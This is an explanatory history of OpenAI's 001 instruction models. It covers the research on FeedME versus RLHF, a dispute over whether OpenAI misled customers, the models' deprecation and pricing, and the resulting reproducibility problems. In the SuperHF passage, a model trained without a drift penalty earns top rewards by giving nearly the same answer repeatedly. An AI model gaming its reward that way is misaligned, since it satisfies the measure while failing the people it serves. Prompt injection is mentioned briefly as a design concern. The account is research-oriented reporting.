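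The follow-up suggested that variety might be preserved by PPO's drift penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. One commenter doubted this, having found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poetry. The commenter pointed out that a model can have many choices for each word and still end every story with a wedding. The follow-up measured the variety of single tokens, so it could have missed this kind of repetition. Its tests show that RLHF was not necessary for the behaviour janus saw, but they are too few to show which method causes more of it.

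Mukobi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using versions of Meta's base model LLaMA-7B. They trained the FeedME version on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs. This filter was looser than OpenAI's, since the better of two answers can still be poor. A separate reward model scored each version's answers to about 1,000 new prompts. The FeedME version scored well, and adding RLHF raised its score only slightly. RLHF raised the score much more when applied to a model trained on 12,379 demonstrations.

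When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, FeedME remained competitive and both RLHF versions in the contest did badly. Mukobi and colleagues had great trouble with PPO, though. In their search for good settings, 37% of the RLHF runs broke down and only 15% increased the reward. OpenAI might have had a different result, since it had more experience with the algorithm and much larger models.

Their method, SuperHF, is closer to FeedME than to PPO. The model writes 16 answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer with a drift penalty, then repeats the process. SuperHF did at least as well as RLHF on most of their tests. Without the penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer again and again. Filtered imitation alone can therefore produce mode collapse, so FeedME is a credible cause of what janus saw in text-davinci-002.

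### Did OpenAI mislead its customers?

In early 2025 a forum post accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The case for the accusation is that OpenAI launched the API models under the name of its RLHF models and with their test results, and for ten months didn't correct the impression that the API models were trained with RLHF too. One participant challenged the others to name anyone who had understood the announcement correctly before the index came out. janus's original post even thanked people at OpenAI for useful discussions, though they may not have known how the company had trained text-davinci-002 or noticed the error.

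OpenAI's defenders answered that the company had never explicitly said the API models were the ones in the paper. It had disclosed in footnote B from the first day that the training method was different, individual researchers had corrected the mistake when asked, and OpenAI eventually named the method in the index. The defenders argued that a company trying to deceive people would have been unlikely to publish the footnote.

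The footnote is a good defense against the charge of lying, but a weak one against the charge of misleading people. "Slightly different" was a poor description of a method that left out reinforcement learning, the main subject of the announcement. A customer could read the footnote carefully and still conclude that OpenAI had used some variant of RLHF.

OpenAI had also promised in the footnote to describe the method in a forthcoming publication. When janus wrote the correction, janus knew of no published information beyond the footnote. In 2023 Ye and colleagues still relied on the index for their account of FeedME, and Mukobi and colleagues credited the method to the InstructGPT paper, which describes SFT and PPO. Apparently neither group knew of an OpenAI paper on FeedME. The index may have been the only result of the promise, and it defined FeedME in a single sentence, without the number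 of answers OpenAI had kept or the names of the models that had written them.

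## Deprecation and shutdown, July 2023 to January 2024

On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down all four 001 models on 4 January 2024. It planned to shut down text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, the 2021 instruct betas and the original GPT-3 models on the same day. All of them ran on the Completions API, the original interface from June 2020, which takes a single block of text.

OpenAI said it was retiring the models to focus on its newer Chat Completions API and to make better use of its computing capacity. With that API, which opened in March 2023, a developer sends a list of messages and labels each one as an instruction, a user's words or an earlier reply. OpenAI argued that this structure often gave better results and lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process. The 001 models received the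 developer's instructions and the user's text in a single string, with no reliable boundary between them.

By then the chat interface accounted for 97% of GPT use on the API. The other 3% was spread across all the completion models, so the 001 models must have received only a small part of the traffic.

In the forum thread *OpenAI Deprecation Summary*, one developer had hoped that OpenAI would cut the old models' prices instead of retiring them, which would have made ambitious projects affordable on a small budget. Another replied that the hardware was better used for newer models with more users, which fits OpenAI's stated reasons. A third added that supporting many versions also takes a lot of staff time.

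Six months was generous by the standards of the time. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's running list of withdrawn models, gives 20 March 2023 as the date of the notice for its Codex programming models and 23 March as their shutdown date. (One of them, code-davinci-002, appears again among the models due to close in January 2024, so some users evidently kept access to it.)

### Switching to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

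From 4 January, OpenAI planned to automatically switch applications that called a base model by its plain name, such as davinci, to a new base model. Developers using the 001 models had to change the model name in their code to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct themselves. An unmaintained application built on text-curie-001 would therefore stop working, while one built on curie would keep running on a different model, and its owner might not notice the change.

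OpenAI called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a "drop-in replacement" and an InstructGPT-style model "trained similarly to text-davinci-003". text-davinci-003 was the PPO model, so the replacement was probably an RLHF model too. Some customers had assumed since January 2022 that they were already using one. The release email, which Durner reproduces in *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*, was vaguer. It compared the training to that of "previous Instruct models such as the text-davinci series", which included both FeedME and PPO models.

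OpenAI had not yet released the replacement in July. It promised the model "in the coming weeks", and LLM Reference's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Instruct)* gives the release date as 19 September 2023. That date is probably right or very nearly so, since Czopek (2023), in *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct avialbilty in Azure OpenAI*, was already asking Microsoft about the new model on the morning of 20 September. Developers without early access had 107 of the 182 days between the announcement and the shutdown, a little over 15 weeks, to test the new model.

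OpenAI began warning developers to migrate before a replacement was available. In *Deprecated Models and Error Messages*, a developer using text-davinci-003 posted an API response from early August 2023 that included a notice to migrate before 4 January "to avoid disruption of service". The developer complained that the notice was disrupting the service. The response also contained the first piece of a completion, so the model was probably working and the application had failed to handle the extra field containing the notice.

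Developers could change the model name in a minute, but the new model behaved slightly differently. Durner pointed out that its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might differ from text-davinci-003's. The same prompt could then have a different number of tokens, which matters to an application that trims its prompts to fit a limit. Developers also had to check whether prompts tuned for one model still gave usable answers on another.

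### One replacement for four sizes

The 001 models had let customers choose how much capability to pay for. OpenAI replaced all four with a single model, which cost $1.50 per million tokens of input and $2.00 per million tokens of output, according to OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*. This was very probably the launch price too: the release email promised a price in line with the other GPT-3.5 Turbo models of the same context length, and OpenAI lists one of those at exactly these rates. The 001 models had one rate for input and output:

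| Model | Final price per million tokens | Change with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | $20.00 | 92.5% cheaper for input, 90% cheaper for output |
| text-curie-001 | $2.00 | 25% cheaper for input, same price for output |
| text-babbage-001 | $0.50 | 3 times the price for input, 4 times for output |
| text-ada-001 | $0.40 | 3.75 times the price for input, 5 times for output |

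This was a very good deal for anyone still on text-davinci-001, though they could have had text-davinci-003 for the same $20 since late 2022. Customers who had picked a small model because it was cheap lost out. If a shop used text-ada-001 to sort customer reviews and sent it a billion tokens a month, its monthly bill would rise from about $400 to at least $1,500. It would presumably get better answers, but that was little help if text-ada-001 was already good enough for the job.

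The small base model babbage-002 was another option, but it had no instruction training, so the shop would have had to go back to prompts with worked examples or fine-tune the model on its own data. OpenAI also seems to have reduced the number of base models. The forum summary lists four planned successors, one for each size, but OpenAI's announcement now lists only babbage-002 and davinci-002.

A customer also asked about speed in a comment on Microsoft's post *Announcing Updates to Azure OpenAI Service Models* by keijik (2023). The customer noted that the old range had let users trade performance against execution speed, and asked how the new model would compare. OpenAI's release email promised the speed of its turbo models but did not compare it with that of the smaller 001 models.

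### The last weeks

OpenAI emailed customers who had recently used the old models, and a week before the deadline it posted a reminder on its forum. The reminder, *PSA*, listed 28 models that OpenAI would turn off on 4 January, including the four 001 models and the two instruct betas from 2021.

Some users thought the shutdown had come early. In *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!*, one user said they had lost access to all the old models while still needing GPT-3 for "documentation tests". Others replied that the models still answered API requests, but the user had only ever worked in the Playground and did not know how to call the API. OpenAI then explained that it had removed the models from the Playground early to alert customers who might have missed its emails, and apologised for the disruption. The company kept to its date for applications, but people who relied on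 the Playground lost access early.

Most of the public regret was about text-davinci-003. In the thread *PLEASE don't remove davinci-003 it performs better as any chatGPT model*, users praised it for writing natural-sounding articles and following detailed instructions. One found it better than the chat models at turning text into structured data, and about three seconds faster than GPT-3.5. Others thought GPT-4 was clearly better. Nobody in the thread asked OpenAI to save text-davinci-001 or the three smaller models, which is not surprising, since text-davinci-003 cost the same as text-davinci-001 and was far more capable than the smaller models.

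After the deadline, requests to the old models returned an error. The thread "The model `text-ada-001` has been deprecated" starts with a user who had tried to use text-davinci-003 and wondered whether the code was at fault. Another user had switched to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but was calling it through the chat interface, which rejected the request because the model worked only with the older interface. The word "instruct" did not indicate this, and OpenAI had spent six months steering developers towards chat.

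### Five more months on Azure

Microsoft also sold access to the 001 models through its Azure cloud service, and kept them running longer than OpenAI did. On 6 July 2023, keijik announced that the models were no longer available to new customers and that existing customers would lose access on 5 July 2024. Microsoft later gave the date as 14 June 2024, and both dates are still cited.

Microsoft retired the models on Azure on 14 June 2024, three weeks earlier than planned. In April 2024, its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* still listed the date as 5 July. The September 2024 version of the page records a change to the date on 4 June, and in it Microsoft wrote that the models "were retired on June 14, 2024". Microsoft gives the same day in its 2026 list of retired models. text-davinci-001 is missing from these tables, but Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated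 models* lists it, also with 14 June. If the 4 June entry was the first notice of the change, customers had ten days' notice of the earlier date.

Azure customers had a further complication, because Microsoft offers each model only in certain data centre regions. text-davinci-001 ran in South Central US and West Europe. A customer replying to Czopek reported that Microsoft listed the replacement on 27 September 2023 for East US and Sweden Central, and that the model was not yet available on their account. Anyone moving from text-davinci-001 would therefore have had to set up in a different region at first.

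### The replacement's own shutdown

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lasted three years, longer than the 001 models it replaced. On 26 September 2025 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut the model down on 28 September 2026, together with babbage-002 and davinci-002, and cited declining use. The shutdown appears to have gone ahead as planned. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer included the model among its upcoming shutdowns, and LLM Reference lists it as retired on 28 September. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public tracker, gives the same end date for the two base models.

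OpenAI has therefore also shut down all the models it named in July 2023 as replacements for its GPT-3 completion models. It recommended gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini as replacements for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but gpt-5-mini is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, less than eleven weeks after gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

### What researchers lost

Researchers can no longer rerun published tests of text-davinci-001. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) notes that OpenAI had offered its large language models only through an API, without the source code or the weights, the parameter values needed to run a copy. OpenAI released the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but there is no sign that it has ever published those of the 001 models.

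The shutdown leaves some questions about the models permanently open. Researchers can no longer get a firmer comparison between davinci and text-davinci-001 by running davinci on more questions than Ye and colleagues did. They also cannot give text-davinci-001 the prompts that exposed mode collapse in text-davinci-002, which would have helped separate the effect of FeedME from that of the base model.

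Several researchers have reported this problem with their own work. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) warns that OpenAI's shutdowns limit the reproducibility of its experiment, and recommends open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. The GPT results in *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), a study of gendered language, have the same limitation. Johnson and Obradovich found in 2024 that they could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study because it had used text-davinci-003. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes that other researchers could still inspect the study's data and code but could not repeat the process that had generated the data.

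The replacement was also less useful for some kinds of research. One common method is to give a model a sentence and measure the probability it assigns to each word. *Do language models practice what they preach?* objects that OpenAI had removed these token-level probabilities for GPT-3.5 models. Durner, however, found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did return probabilities. The likely explanation comes from a forum user, who remarked that OpenAI seemed to have turned them off for text in the prompt but still returned them for text the model wrote.

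How much a shutdown matters depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who wanted to record how a product behaved in 2022 had to use that product, and their record remains valid. For learning what a training method does, a closed model was a weak choice even before the shutdown, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about its training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice between open and closed models as a critical methodological decision, and finds little guidance on when a closed model is adequate.

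Open weights only partly solve this problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the fifteen models originally named in the study, including gemma3:12b, disappeared within about a month from the service it used. Someone with suitable hardware could still run gemma3:12b elsewhere because Google publishes its weights, but the weights of text-davinci-001 are not available to download.

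The 001 models were an early case of a problem that is now routine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication, and in 2.9% the model was retired before the paper was published. Models also seem to be retired sooner than they used to be. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical lifetime at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The 001 models lasted just over 23 months, near the top of the older range.

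OpenAI does not seem to have answered these researchers publicly. The closest remedy in its current policy is that, in some cases, developers "may be able to provision dedicated capacity" after a shutdown by contacting the sales team. That might suit a large company with an application it cannot easily change, but it is unlikely to help a university group that wants to repeat a few thousand prompts. There is no indication that OpenAI offered this option for the 001 models.

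OpenAI has also taken down its model index, which is now available in a web archive. OpenAI still had the table of final prices on its deprecations page in August 2026 but appears to have removed it by November.
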